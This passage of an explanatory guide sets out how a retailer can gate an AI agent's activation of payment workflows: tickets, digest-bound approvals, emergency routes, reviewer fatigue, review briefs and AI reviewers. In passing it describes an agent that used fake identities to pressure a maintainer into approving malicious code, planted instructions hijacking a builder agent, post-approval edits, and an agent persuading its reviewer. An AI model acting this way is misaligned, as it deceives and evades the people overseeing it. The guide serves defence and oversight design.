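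| 3. The agent requests activation in production. Omar approves, and the ticket passes all five checks. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Allow.** The gate marks the ticket as used. |
| 4. The request is the same as number 3, but Lena approves it. | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | **Refuse.** Lena gave the agent the task, so her approval doesn't count. |
| 5. Omar approves, but the ticket is for the newsletter workflow. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | **Refuse.** The ticket is real and has its approval, but it names another workflow. |
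| 6. The agent adds a check for earlier refunds. Omar approves the new version, and the agent reuses the ticket from number 3. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | **Refuse.** The edit is an improvement, but it needs its own ticket. |
| 7. Omar approves, but ServiceNow doesn't respond. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unknown | **Refuse for now.** Someone can retry when ServiceNow is back. |
| 8. At 00:20 Omar asks to restore the last approved version. Ines approves, and an emergency ticket names the workflow and the incident. | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Allow.** The gate alerts a manager, and a full review follows the next working day. |

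The gate refuses request 6 because it can't distinguish good edits from bad ones, so a used ticket that could authorise a good edit could also authorise a bad one. The refusal will seem pedantic to anyone waiting for the improvement, and a new normal ticket takes the retailer some time. If small fixes like this are frequent, the company can shorten their approval route.

### When the ticket system is unreachable

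The gate refuses request 7, although the ticket is probably fine. Even if the gate had kept a copy from an hour ago, an approver could have cancelled the ticket since then, perhaps because the payment company had announced maintenance. Accepting old copies would also give an attacker a reason to block the connection to ServiceNow after a ticket had lost its approval.

The refusal delays only new activations, as an executor outage does. The gate can retry every few minutes, but it should repeat all the checks each time, because Omar may have withdrawn his approval or the ticket's window may have closed in the meantime.

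If ServiceNow is often down, employees will look for ways around the gate, so the retailer should make the connection more reliable. Changing the rule to "allow if there is no answer" would remove the ticket check during outages, when nobody can see what is going on.

### An emergency at midnight

In request 8, a new version of the refund workflow went live in the evening and has started paying some customers twice. Omar, who is on call, first stops the workflow, which requires no ticket. On most nights he should leave it off until morning, because a refund that arrives a few hours late does little harm. But this time the retailer has recalled a product and promised thousands of customers refunds by breakfast.

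Omar opens an emergency ticket, linked to the incident, and asks to restore the version that ran until yesterday. Ines, who is also on call and one of the board's emergency approvers, checks the request and approves it. The gate then applies its usual rule. The environment is production, Ines didn't make the request, an employee has already reviewed the old version, and the ticket names the workflow and covers the next two hours. The agent may help Omar find the fault, but the gate should refuse every emergency request from an agent's account.

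A new fix would be riskier than the old version. The agent could write one in minutes, but two tired people would have to judge it in the middle of the night. If no earlier version is safe to restore, Omar should probably leave the workflow off and have an employee pay the most urgent refunds by hand.

Organisations differ on when an emergency change must be documented. ServiceNow's emergency route still requires the board's approvers to agree first. Under Stanford University's *High Level Process Flow by Change Type*, an emergency change starts from a highest-priority incident and staff record it afterwards. Recording it afterwards saves time but leaves the gate with no ticket to check. The retailer should therefore require a short emergency ticket before activation and leave the detailed assessment for the next day.

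If ServiceNow is down as well, or Ines doesn't answer the phone, the gate will refuse the request. Omar's last resort is the separate publishing account that the retailer keeps for urgent cases. Similarly, since March 2023 GitHub has let administrators "break glass" by bypassing all of an environment's protection rules and forcing a waiting job to proceed (GitHub, 2023). However, any administrator can do this at any time, not only in emergencies. A sealed account with an alarm is safer because every use is easy to notice. Clearing the protected setting on n8n is a poor substitute because it also lets other people edit live workflows, and someone has to remember to restore the setting.

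On the next working day, someone who took no part in the incident should review it. The reviewer confirms that it was an emergency, that Omar restored the version he had named, and that the payment company's records match the refunds the retailer intended to pay overnight. The reviewer then decides whether the restored version stays live. To enforce a deadline, the gate can have the executor stop the workflow at 6 p.m. if nobody has recorded a review. Stopping is acceptable for refunds, but for a workflow that screens payments for fraud, the executor should alert a manager instead.

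The retailer should also count how many activations use the emergency route. Two a year would suggest the route is working as intended, but if the count reaches two a week, employees are probably using it because normal approvals are too slow. The company should then speed up those approvals before people get used to the exception.

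## Checking that the exact version going live was reviewed

A workflow can change between its approval and its activation. If the gate checks only whether someone has approved "the refund workflow", any edit made in the meantime can go live unreviewed. The gate therefore has to record which version a person approved and compare it with the version about to go live.

### Review states

Harvey makes AI software for lawyers. Its *Updated Workflow Builder Permissions* (2025) announced that a "Submit for approval" button would replace the Publish button for people who build workflows, and that only administrators could approve or reject what they submit. Builders don't have to remember to seek approval, because they no longer have a Publish button. But an agent can publish without a button if the platform has a programming interface, so the platform must also refuse the agent's publishing call.

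A fuller process has five states. Each version of a workflow has its own state, so the live version can be approved while a newer one is still a draft.

| State of a version | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent or an employee is still working on it. | Submitted |
| Submitted | A fixed copy is waiting for a decision. | Approved, rejected, out of date |
| Approved | A person with the right role has accepted this copy. | Out of date |
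| Rejected | The reviewer has refused it. | None |
| Out of date | An edit, the passage of time or a withdrawal has ended the review. | None |

The agent may submit a draft, but only an approver may approve or reject it. The gate automatically marks versions as outdated. A rejected or outdated version can't later become approved. The agent has to submit a new version, even if the contents are identical, so that the approver makes a new decision.

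On Torq, a platform for automating security work, changes made after submission stay in a draft separate from the submitted copy, and the builder has to submit each new version separately, according to Torq's *Implement a workflow approval flow*. But Torq contributors can publish workflows themselves, so an agent with that role could skip the review. On BlinkOps, a similar platform, the approver can compare the submitted version with the published one before deciding.

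n8n now has workflow reviews too. A user can submit a version for review instead of publishing it, and n8n blocks publishing of that workflow while the review is open. Since submitting is an alternative to publishing, the retailer should still withhold `workflow:publish` from its agent.

### Approved, edited, activated

Suppose the retailer keeps a single copy of the refund workflow, which the agent edits and an executor publishes. At 10:00 Omar approves a version with a limit of 200 euros. At 10:20 the agent changes the limit to 2,000 euros, perhaps because a colleague wanted to try larger refunds and forgot the workflow was about to go live. At 11:00 the executor finds Omar's approval and calls `publish_workflow` with only the workflow's identifier, so n8n publishes the current draft. A customer who asks for 1,900 euros will receive it without any employee seeing the request.

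The log would look normal because Omar had the right role, the ticket listed the right workflow, and the approval came before the activation. An attacker could also cause this fault on purpose. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from a foundation for open-source security, warns of a "just-in-time attack" in which someone adds dangerous code just before a merge.

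The two-project arrangement on n8n makes the fault less likely because the agent can't edit the copy in the live project. But an administrator could copy the draft across again after approval and bring the agent's latest edits with it.

The retailer can repair the fault as follows:

1. When the agent submits a version, the gate saves a copy and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
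2. Omar reviews that copy. The approval record contains the identifiers of the workflow and the version, the digest, Omar's name and the time.
3. When someone requests activation, the gate fetches the version from n8n and computes the digest again.
4. If the two digests match, the executor calls `publish_workflow` with the identifier of that version.
5. The executor compares the active version's identifier, which n8n returns, with the one in the approval record.

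If someone asks to activate the 2,000-euro version, the gate finds a different digest and rejects the request. The executor must name the version in step 4 because the draft could change between the check and publication. If the executor instead published "the current draft", that change would go live.

monday.com's publishing tool requires an identifier for the draft as well as one for the workflow, as *Publish Workflow (Platform MCP)* specifies. This prevents the executor from publishing the wrong draft by omission. But the agent can edit a draft after creating it, and the identifier presumably stays the same. On monday.com, the retailer should therefore block edits from the final digest check until publication is complete.

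An employee who publishes by hand must select the reviewed version from the version history, as when restarting a stopped workflow. If they use the Publish button instead, n8n at least lets them compare the latest changes with the live version before confirming.

### Binding an approval to a digest

The gate has to compute the digest itself. If the agent supplied it, the agent could send the digest of the 200-euro version together with the identifier of the 2,000-euro version.

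Two exports of the same workflow may differ in ways that don't matter, such as the order of the fields or the position of a step on the screen. The gate should first convert the workflow to a standard form that sorts the fields and omits screen positions. Omitting too little is safer than omitting too much, because an irrelevant difference only causes an unnecessary review, while a wrongly omitted field can change without anyone noticing.

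On n8n, the tool for fetching a saved version returns its steps and connections, while a different tool, `get_workflow_details`, returns the workflow's settings, such as its time zone. The digest should cover both, since settings changes go live by themselves.

If the executor attaches the payment credential after the review, the live workflow will differ from the file that Omar approved. To allow for this, the gate can put a fixed placeholder where the credential belongs when it computes the digest. The executor then checks separately that the live workflow uses the credential named in the executor's own settings.

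A version identifier alone is less reliable than a digest. When someone restores an old version on n8n, the platform saves it under a new identifier, although the steps are the same. n8n may also delete old versions, which would leave an approval referring to a version that no longer exists. On plans that offer it, naming a version protects it from automatic deletion, so the retailer should name every version it approves.

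### Single use, expiry and cancellation

A matching digest doesn't prove that an approval is still good. In the gate's rule, the review check V becomes a conjunction of its own:

V = approved ∧ same digest ∧ unused ∧ unexpired

Each approval should allow only one activation, because an approved version can later turn out to be faulty. Suppose the retailer replaced the May version of the refund workflow after finding that it sometimes paid customers twice. The May version still matches its digest, so if its approval were reusable, anyone who could submit an activation request could reactivate it without a new approval.

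Retrying a failed publication should not require a second approval. n8n publishes in the background, and some of a workflow's triggers may start while others fail, for example because a connected application is unavailable. n8n then keeps the new version published and lets the user publish again to retry the failed triggers. The gate can allow the retry under the same approval if the version is unchanged and no other version has gone live since.

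Approvals should expire because even an unchanged workflow can become out of date. If Omar approves a refund workflow on Monday and the retailer stops refunding opened cosmetics on Wednesday, the workflow will still apply the old policy. Three working days is probably a suitable limit for that approval, which also shouldn't outlast the change ticket's time window. Approval for a workflow that posts the canteen menu could last a month.

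If the executor always publishes the approved version by its identifier, a later draft can't go live by accident, and the approval could reasonably stand after an edit. But the edit may mean that someone has found a mistake in the approved version, so for workflows that move money, the gate should cancel the approval as soon as anyone edits the workflow and tell the approver why. Even if the agent changes the limit back to 200 euros, the approval should stay cancelled until Omar has seen what happened.

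If any edit cancels the approval, anyone who can edit the workflow can delay it. n8n saves edits automatically within seconds, so a colleague who changes a label while looking around could cancel an approval that took an hour to obtain. The agent should do further work on a separate copy while it waits. For the canteen menu, the retailer can let the approved version go live and leave the new edits in the draft.

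### How GitHub treats outdated approvals

If a retailer keeps its n8n workflows in Git, GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes afterward, but only if an administrator has turned on the option to dismiss stale approvals. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub records the set of changes in a pull request at the moment of approval. With the option on, GitHub withdraws the approval if that set changes, and nobody can merge until someone approves again. Without it, new code can enter the main version under an old approval.

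An approval can become outdated even if the author has edited nothing. Since June 2023, GitHub has also dismissed approvals when a pull request's merge base changes, according to its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023). The merge base is the most recent commit that the new code and the main version share. GitHub usually keeps the approval if the change of base brings in nothing new.

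Administrators can choose a milder option that keeps earlier approvals valid but requires someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve that push. GitHub calls this a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and says dismissing stale reviews is safer if a team worries about unapproved content entering an approved pull request. An agent that keeps editing after approval creates that risk, so the retailer should dismiss stale reviews. It should also apply the rules to administrators, who are exempt by default.

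Even with these settings, a GitHub approval applies to a set of changes, so the merged result can still contain a combination that nobody has reviewed. The double conversion to cents could arise this way if one pull request added the conversion to the refund workflow and another added it to a shared routine, even though each change would be correct by itself. GitHub can require a branch to be up to date with the main version before merging, so that automatic tests run on the combination. The gate should compute its digests from the complete merged workflow and the shared routine, and an employee should review those files as they will run.

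### The Guarded Commits design

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a general design for approving irreversible actions by AI agents. Only the commit adapter, a kind of executor, holds the credential for the action. Approvals go into a ledger that programs can add to but not rewrite. Each entry also preserves the evidence the reviewer saw. For the refund workflow, that might include the comparison with the previous version and the results of a simulated run.

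Before the adapter acts, it checks four conditions:

1. The process passed through the required approval. A process may have several routes to the same action, and different routes may need different approvals. The adapter compares a record of the route taken, which the language model never supplies, with a plan that another program has validated. An approval on the retailer's normal route would not cover its emergency route.
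2. The decision used the version of the rules, and the state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the process began.
3. The item about to run has the same digest as the one the person approved. If Omar lowers the limit to 150 euros while approving, the ledger stores digests of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may run.
4. Any reused or automatic decision has passed its own tests.

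If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. The second condition lets a process that began before a rule change continue under the old rules, so after tightening its rules, the retailer should cancel and restart all open requests.

The system can reuse an earlier decision if the rules are the same, the situation is equivalent, and the earlier reviewer's authority still meets the requirement. It tests equivalence by comparing keys built from the relevant facts. For a code change, the key contains the repository, the version of the rules, a digest of the automatic check results, and the changes in a standard form. If the keys don't match exactly, the decision goes back to a person. Each reuse creates a new ledger entry that points to the original decision, so an old approval never directly authorises a new action.

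When Omar asked at midnight to restore the previous refund workflow, an employee had already reviewed that version. A new entry could point to that review, so nobody would have to study every step again. Ines would still have to approve the emergency activation, because the earlier reviewer knew nothing about the incident.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested reuse on 271,035 public traces, or records of past decisions. They replayed the traces mostly in chronological order and compared the system's choices with people's decisions. They also tried adding automatic rules, such as letting documentation-only changes skip review.

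| Recorded decisions | Traces | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement with people | Reviews avoided with rules added | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Machine translations for Wikipedia | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Suggestions to writers | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% (no rule) | 27.6% |

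The disagreement figures are shares of all traces, including those that a person still reviewed. Of the writing-suggestion reviews that reuse avoided, about 38% would have ended differently. The key for writing suggestions contained the preceding text and the prompt template, so it probably left out much of what the writers cared about. Code changes are the closest match to workflow edits, and reuse avoided less than 1% of code-change reviews. Reuse would therefore probably avoid few of the retailer's reviews unless the retailer often restores old versions.

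The translation result is a reason to be cautious about automatic rules. One rule let short, low-risk passages skip review if they passed certain checks, but the recorded human decision differed from the rule's in roughly 63% of the additional cases it covered. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since a translator may polish a sentence that was already acceptable. The ledger let the researchers trace the additional disagreement to this rule, which might not have been possible with an ordinary list of approvals.

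In other tests, the system reproduced the recorded digest in all 252,386 cases with stored content. It also correctly accepted or rejected 999 artificial plans, some with a missing or unsuitable approval step. These results show that the design is feasible, but not that it works better than existing tools, because the researchers didn't compare it with a deployed system such as GitHub's branch protection. The public data also contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so they tested the authority check with invented data. The design depends on the agent being unable to reach the credential. It also covers only one decision-maker per approval step, so a retailer that wants two approvers for supplier payments would have to extend it.

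### Separating writing from running

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents that follows a stricter rule, under which no party may both write and run the same bytes. One party writes the file, a gate records the digest of the approved bytes, and another party runs exactly those bytes, which it cannot change. The idea comes from W^X, a memory protection that lets a program write to a region of memory or execute it, but never both.

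In the simplest case, an agent edits a Makefile, a file of commands for building software. Only a human can run L3M's "bless" command, which approves the Makefile. The digest covers the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls. If the agent changes any of them, L3M won't run the Makefile until a human approves it again. The agent also can't supply arguments for the run, since those could change what the approved commands do.

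L3M can also divide the work between two agents. A builder writes and compiles a program but may not run it, while a runner receives the finished program by its digest and may not alter it. If planted instructions take over the builder, the program it produces does nothing until someone hands it to the runner. The builder still needs a sandbox because compiling can execute code. The researchers used Lean, a programming language that can verify proofs, to prove properties of many individual checks. They argue, but have not proved, that the checks combine into a safe system.

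The agent would write the refund workflow, Omar would approve it, and the platform would run the approved version. Applied everywhere, the rule would also stop the agent from testing its own drafts, so the retailer can relax it on the test installation, where no real money moves. Even in production, the rule doesn't stop a customer's message from influencing an AI step in an unchanged workflow.

### What a digest misses

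A digest covers only the contents of the file, but a live workflow also depends on things outside it. For each dependency, the retailer has to decide whether to prevent it from changing, review changes to it, or limit the harm it can do.

A sub-workflow can change while the workflow that calls it keeps the same digest. L3M's treatment of included files suggests listing the live version and digest of every sub-workflow in the approval record. The gate can check the list at activation, but on n8n someone could publish a new version of the sub-workflow the next day. Publishing a shared sub-workflow should therefore require a review of every payment workflow that uses it. Alternatively, the retailer could copy the sub-workflow's steps into the refund workflow, so that the refund workflow's digest covers them. This is simpler to control, but employees would have to correct any fault in each copy.

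A reviewed version can also fail to go live. A user in the forum thread *Change from "Save/Activate" to "Publish" for workflows* reported being "burned several times" after forgetting to publish changes to sub-workflows. Manual runs on n8n use the draft of a sub-workflow, so Omar could approve a successful test of a new routine while production still used the old one. A list of live versions would show the difference.

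The digest covers a prompt written inside a workflow step, but not one the step reads from a table or a web page. The refund workflow should therefore keep its prompt inside the step. If several workflows share a prompt, each should use a fixed version of it, as n8n allows for its assistants' skills. n8n also lists the skills fixed at an older version, so an employee can decide when to update them.

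n8n's assistants pose another problem. The `publish_agent` tool accepts a version identifier only for a version that someone has published before, so a new draft always goes live as it stands at that moment. n8n does use a hash (another word for a digest) to refuse an edit if the draft has changed since the editor last read it, but `publish_agent` has no such check. The executor should stop all edits to the assistant and its skills, compare the draft with the approved copy, and then publish. Afterwards it should read the published version back and unpublish it if anything differs.

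Tables are harder to freeze because many exist so that staff can change them. If the digest included the table of customers exempt from the 200-euro limit, adding a customer to the table would make the approval out of date. The retailer could accept that for a table that changes twice a year. For one that changes daily, it should restrict who can add rows and put an upper limit inside the workflow to reduce the damage a wrong row can do. For example, the workflow could send any request above 500 euros to an employee, even if the customer is exempt.

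If an AI step is set to use a provider's latest model, the provider can change the model without any action by the retailer, and the new one may handle an ambiguous refund request differently. Where the provider offers fixed model versions, the retailer should specify one in the workflow, so that switching models changes the digest and requires a new approval. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the retailer should plan to review a replacement before the retirement date.

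If the provider offers no fixed version, the retailer can run a set of old refund requests through the AI step every day, with payments switched off, and stop the workflow if the answers change noticeably. This test could miss a rare error, so it is safer if the model only extracts the order number and the amount, and ordinary steps check both against the order records and apply the 200-euro limit. A changed model could still misread a request, but it couldn't raise the limit or invent an order.

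## Making the human checkpoint a real decision

The gate can verify that Omar approved the exact version going live, but not that he read it. A reviewer's attention tends to decline as requests pile up, which researchers call approval fatigue. The retailer therefore has to decide how many activations a person should review, what that person sees, and whether an AI reviewer can do some of the reviews.

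### What an approval rate shows

In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, published by Amazon, Giri and Raina (2026) analysed one week of interactive sessions in the command-line version of Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. In 13.4% of sessions, approvals were off from the start.

An approval rate of 97.1% isn't enough to establish that users were rubber-stamping requests, because nobody knows how many they should have refused. A perfect reviewer would produce that rate if 2.9% of the requests were bad, and so would a careless reviewer who caught a tenth of the bad requests if 29% were bad. The sessions without approvals are better evidence of fatigue, since those users had decided that the prompts weren't worth answering, although some may have been working in a sandbox where little could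 go wrong.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, probably an underestimate because they were reporting on themselves. Salerno and colleagues warn software designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If Omar has approved the last five versions of a workflow, the platform shouldn't offer to approve the sixth for him.

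### How often reviewers catch a bad request

Measuring attention requires showing people requests they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest such study, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with an agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

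The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Omar would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check as a replacement for the prompts. But neither fact easily explains the drop within sessions, which is what approval fatigue would produce.

Other studies found higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, including reading bank transactions and buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excess ones. Some of the excess actions may have been approved more out of preference than inattention, since nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to the airport to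 confirm a flight.

People rarely notice a problem they don't expect. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of résumés, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception.

These catch rates range from under 10% to about 60%, probably partly because bad requests were more common in some studies than in others. They made up more than a third of the requests in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. A retailer's reviewers will mostly see sound workflows, so the lower figures are the safer guide. None of the three studies tested people who had time to examine a workflow before approving its activation.

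### Brandwine's argument

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, doubts that people can keep reviewing reliably when they have to do it repeatedly. In The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, an interview from June 2026, Brandwine connected the problem to the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* recounts Brandwine's example of a hospital emergency room, where a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but staff become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Brandwine said that people who approve agents' actions start well, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

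Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, logs record on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it is accountable for the result. Policies block destructive actions and limit each agent's privileges. The retailer should adopt all of these measures, but identifying who is responsible for 1,000 wrong refunds doesn't recover the money.

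The best reply to Brandwine is that people activate workflows much less often than they approve commands, and each activation matters much more. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a session, the user would see about 32 prompts at Kiro's rate. A retailer that activates 60 workflows a month makes about three decisions per working day, and each covers every later run. Anthropic's data gives this reply some support. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can discuss than with a line of code in the middle of their work. It doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in plans, because a user can reject a plan simply for preferring another approach.

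Amazon itself relies on such decisions. It made peer review mandatory for production access after the Cost Explorer interruption. But making approval requests rare solves only part of the problem. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. And if one payment workflow in 20 is faulty and Omar reviews ten a month, he will see a faulty one about every two months, and approving will be correct every time in between. He needs a brief that makes the fault easy to find.

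### What the refund reviewer needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the presentation of a request matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

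The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. One group saw a short description of the action and approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact file and recipient, and approved 43.3%. A third also saw the user's original restriction and a log of earlier events, and approved 32.5%. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but with one sentence connecting the relevant events and stating the consequence, and approved 24.2%. Showing people more of the facts had a clearer benefit than connecting them. The improvement from the third group to the fourth is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

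Better briefs take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the connected facts. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

Suppose the refund workflow is live and the agent submits a version that adds a check for earlier refunds. A useful brief for Omar might contain the following entries:

| Part of the brief | Entry for this version | Where the gate gets it |
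|---|---|---|
| Difference from the live version | One new step looks up earlier refunds for the same order. Repeat requests now go to an employee. | A comparison of the two stored versions |
| Trigger | Every submission of the refund form, at any hour. Last month there were about 40 a day. | The workflow file and the platform's run history |
| Credentials | The real payment account, which can send money, and the order records, which the workflow can only read | The executor's settings |
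| Largest possible effect | Just under 200 euros per order, with no limit on the number of orders per day | The limits written into the steps |
| Test results | With payments simulated, 196 of 200 past requests gave the same result as an employee's decision. The other four are listed with the reasons. | A test run that the agent didn't control |
| How to undo it | Unpublish, then publish the previous version by its identifier. This doesn't recover refunds already paid. | The version history |

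The entry on the largest effect may be the most useful, because it can reveal something missing. Every step in this version is correct, but Omar can see that nothing limits the daily total. He might return the draft and ask for a maximum of 100 refunds a day, which would keep one day's losses below 20,000 euros. A program can calculate the largest effect by multiplying the highest payment by the highest number of payments, and should write "no limit" if it can't find one of them.

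Comparing the workflow with the live version can't reveal a rule missing from both. The brief should therefore list each rule in the retailer's refund policy next to the workflow step that carries it out. If the policy requires customers to return the goods before getting a refund and no step checks for this, Omar sees an empty space next to that rule. The brief should also include Lena's original request word for word, so that he compares the workflow with what she asked for rather than with the agent's version of it.

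The gate, not the agent, should compile these facts. The agent can add an explanation in a separate box marked as its own. An agent's case for approval can be actively misleading. In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, Neely (2026) describes a test, disclosed by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent with some safety filters switched off tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. A human reviewer caught it, so people can withstand such pressure, but the institute said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

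Warnings need the same care, because Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent, apparently by making it look transparent. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to check. A permanent banner telling Omar to "review carefully" would therefore do little. He would find it much harder to ignore a message that he has to open, with a link to a test request showing that the new version can pay customers twice.

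Even a good brief may not be enough when a danger depends on a chain of steps. Hossain and colleagues found no gain from the connected version on such requests, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 in both of the better-informed groups. If another workflow adds customers to the exemptions table that the refund workflow reads, one sentence probably won't make that clear, but a small diagram of what feeds into the payment step might.

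### The finished brief at Kiro

The brief that Kiro's agent writes when an alarm goes off is a good example. In the Sunday-morning case Somarouthu describes, a model's responses were stalling midway. The agent wrote that customers were affected and ruled out all but two explanations, a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity. It linked each claim to the query that produced it. The on-call engineer replied with one sentence, choosing between escalating the case and addressing the bug.

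The engineer spent almost no time writing one sentence, but it was a real decision because the brief had left a question open and the engineer could have chosen either answer. A reviewer has less reason to think when the only choices are a large "Approve" button and a small "Reject" link. The refund agent could similarly list the questions it settled by assumption, such as whether a request for exactly 200 euros counts as small, and ask Omar to answer them.

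The Kiro agent writes the whole brief, which is a weakness if it has misunderstood the alarm. The links reduce this risk because the engineer can check a claim at its source. For unclear cases, the team also asks models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

### How much time review takes, and what it catches

Let N be the number of activations a month, f the share that are faulty, c the share of faults that reviewers catch, and m the minutes per review. Then

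Faults that go live = N × f × (1 − c)

Review time = N × m

The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. The retailer activates 60 workflows a month. A fault costs 10,000 euros in a workflow that moves money, 500 euros in one that writes to customers, and 20 euros in one that sends internal notices. Five percent of each kind are faulty. A 10-minute review catches 40% of faults, and a 40-minute review catches 70%.

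Reviewers could spend 10 minutes on every activation, or they could sort activations by risk and spend 40 minutes on those that move money, 10 on those that write to customers, and none on internal notices. Either policy takes ten hours a month.

| Kind of workflow | Activations | Faulty | Faults that go live if a person reviews everything | Faults that go live with risk tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
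| Moves money | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Writes to customers | 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sends internal notices | 30 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **60** | **3.0** | **1.8** | **2.25** |
| **Expected monthly cost of faults** | | | **3,318 euros** | **1,830 euros** |

With tiers, more faults go live, but they cost the retailer 45% less. Reviewing internal notices takes five hours a month and prevents only 12 euros of damage. Nearly all of the gain comes from spending those hours on payment workflows instead.

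That gain depends on longer reviews catching more faults. If Omar spends 40 minutes on a payment workflow but still catches only 40% of them, the two policies cost almost the same. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, reviewing everything would let about 2.6 of the three monthly faults go live. A retailer in that position should improve the brief or put firmer limits in the workflows before adding reviewers.

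Tiers also fail if a dangerous workflow is put in the wrong one. Each payment workflow that goes live as an "internal notice" adds 350 euros to the expected cost, because it skips a review that would have caught 70% of faults. On these figures, tiers remain the cheaper policy until more than four of the ten payment workflows are in the wrong tier.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The system would always refuse some actions, always allow others, and send the rest to a person. According to the paper, categories that are too coarse can block safe actions, while very fine ones can become a burden to maintain. Three or four categories are probably enough for a retailer. The gate should assign each action's category from facts it can look up, such as whether a credential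 can move money.

### AI reviewers

Amazon introduced "Approve for me" in November 2026 to reduce the number of prompts in Kiro. The user's permission rules apply first. If no rule covers an action, a language model allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. If the model blocks something in each of three consecutive steps, the user gets the prompts again.

Amazon's staff had used the feature for two weeks when Giri and Raina published their figures. In a one-week sample, rules settled around 70% of actions and the model reviewed around 30%. Of the actions it reviewed, roughly 97% went ahead or otherwise didn't require asking the user. The model sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The median review took less than a second. The model therefore sent about 0.6% of all actions to a person.

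The feature reduces interruptions, but the figures don't show whether it is safe, since they don't count the dangerous actions the model let through or the harmless ones it blocked. The model handles 97% of requests without asking, and people approved 97.1%, but neither rate shows how good those decisions were.

Anthropic has measured its own equivalent for Claude Code, auto mode, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the experiment with testers. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so putting one of these testers behind it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

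The model did worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which an agent had been too eager. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. An AI reviewer could likewise treat the employee's remark about small refunds not having to wait as permission to publish.

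A faulty workflow may also contain nothing that looks dangerous. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on software patches that passed the usual tests but failed stricter ones. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches at three levels of effort. More effort helped, but every model accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches at every level. The true rate is uncertain because, for 32 of the 55, the written request may not have required what the stricter test checked. A workflow that pays refunds before the goods come back is much more like these patches than like a command to delete a database.

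*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) offers a partial remedy. A reviewer that sees only the code can compare it with other code, but not with what somebody wanted. The retailer should give the AI reviewer the refund policy and Lena's request. The retailer should leave out the building agent's explanation, as Anthropic does, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve the automation.

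The retailer could afford to run an AI review on every activation, since reviews by Opus, the most expensive of the three models, averaged about nine cents each. For payment workflows, it could use the AI review in addition to Omar's. Omar should record his own verdict before he sees the AI's, because a reassuring result might make him read less closely.

### When one agent approving another is self-approval

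Two agents count as one party, even if they have different names and accounts, when whatever misled the first would also lead the second to approve.

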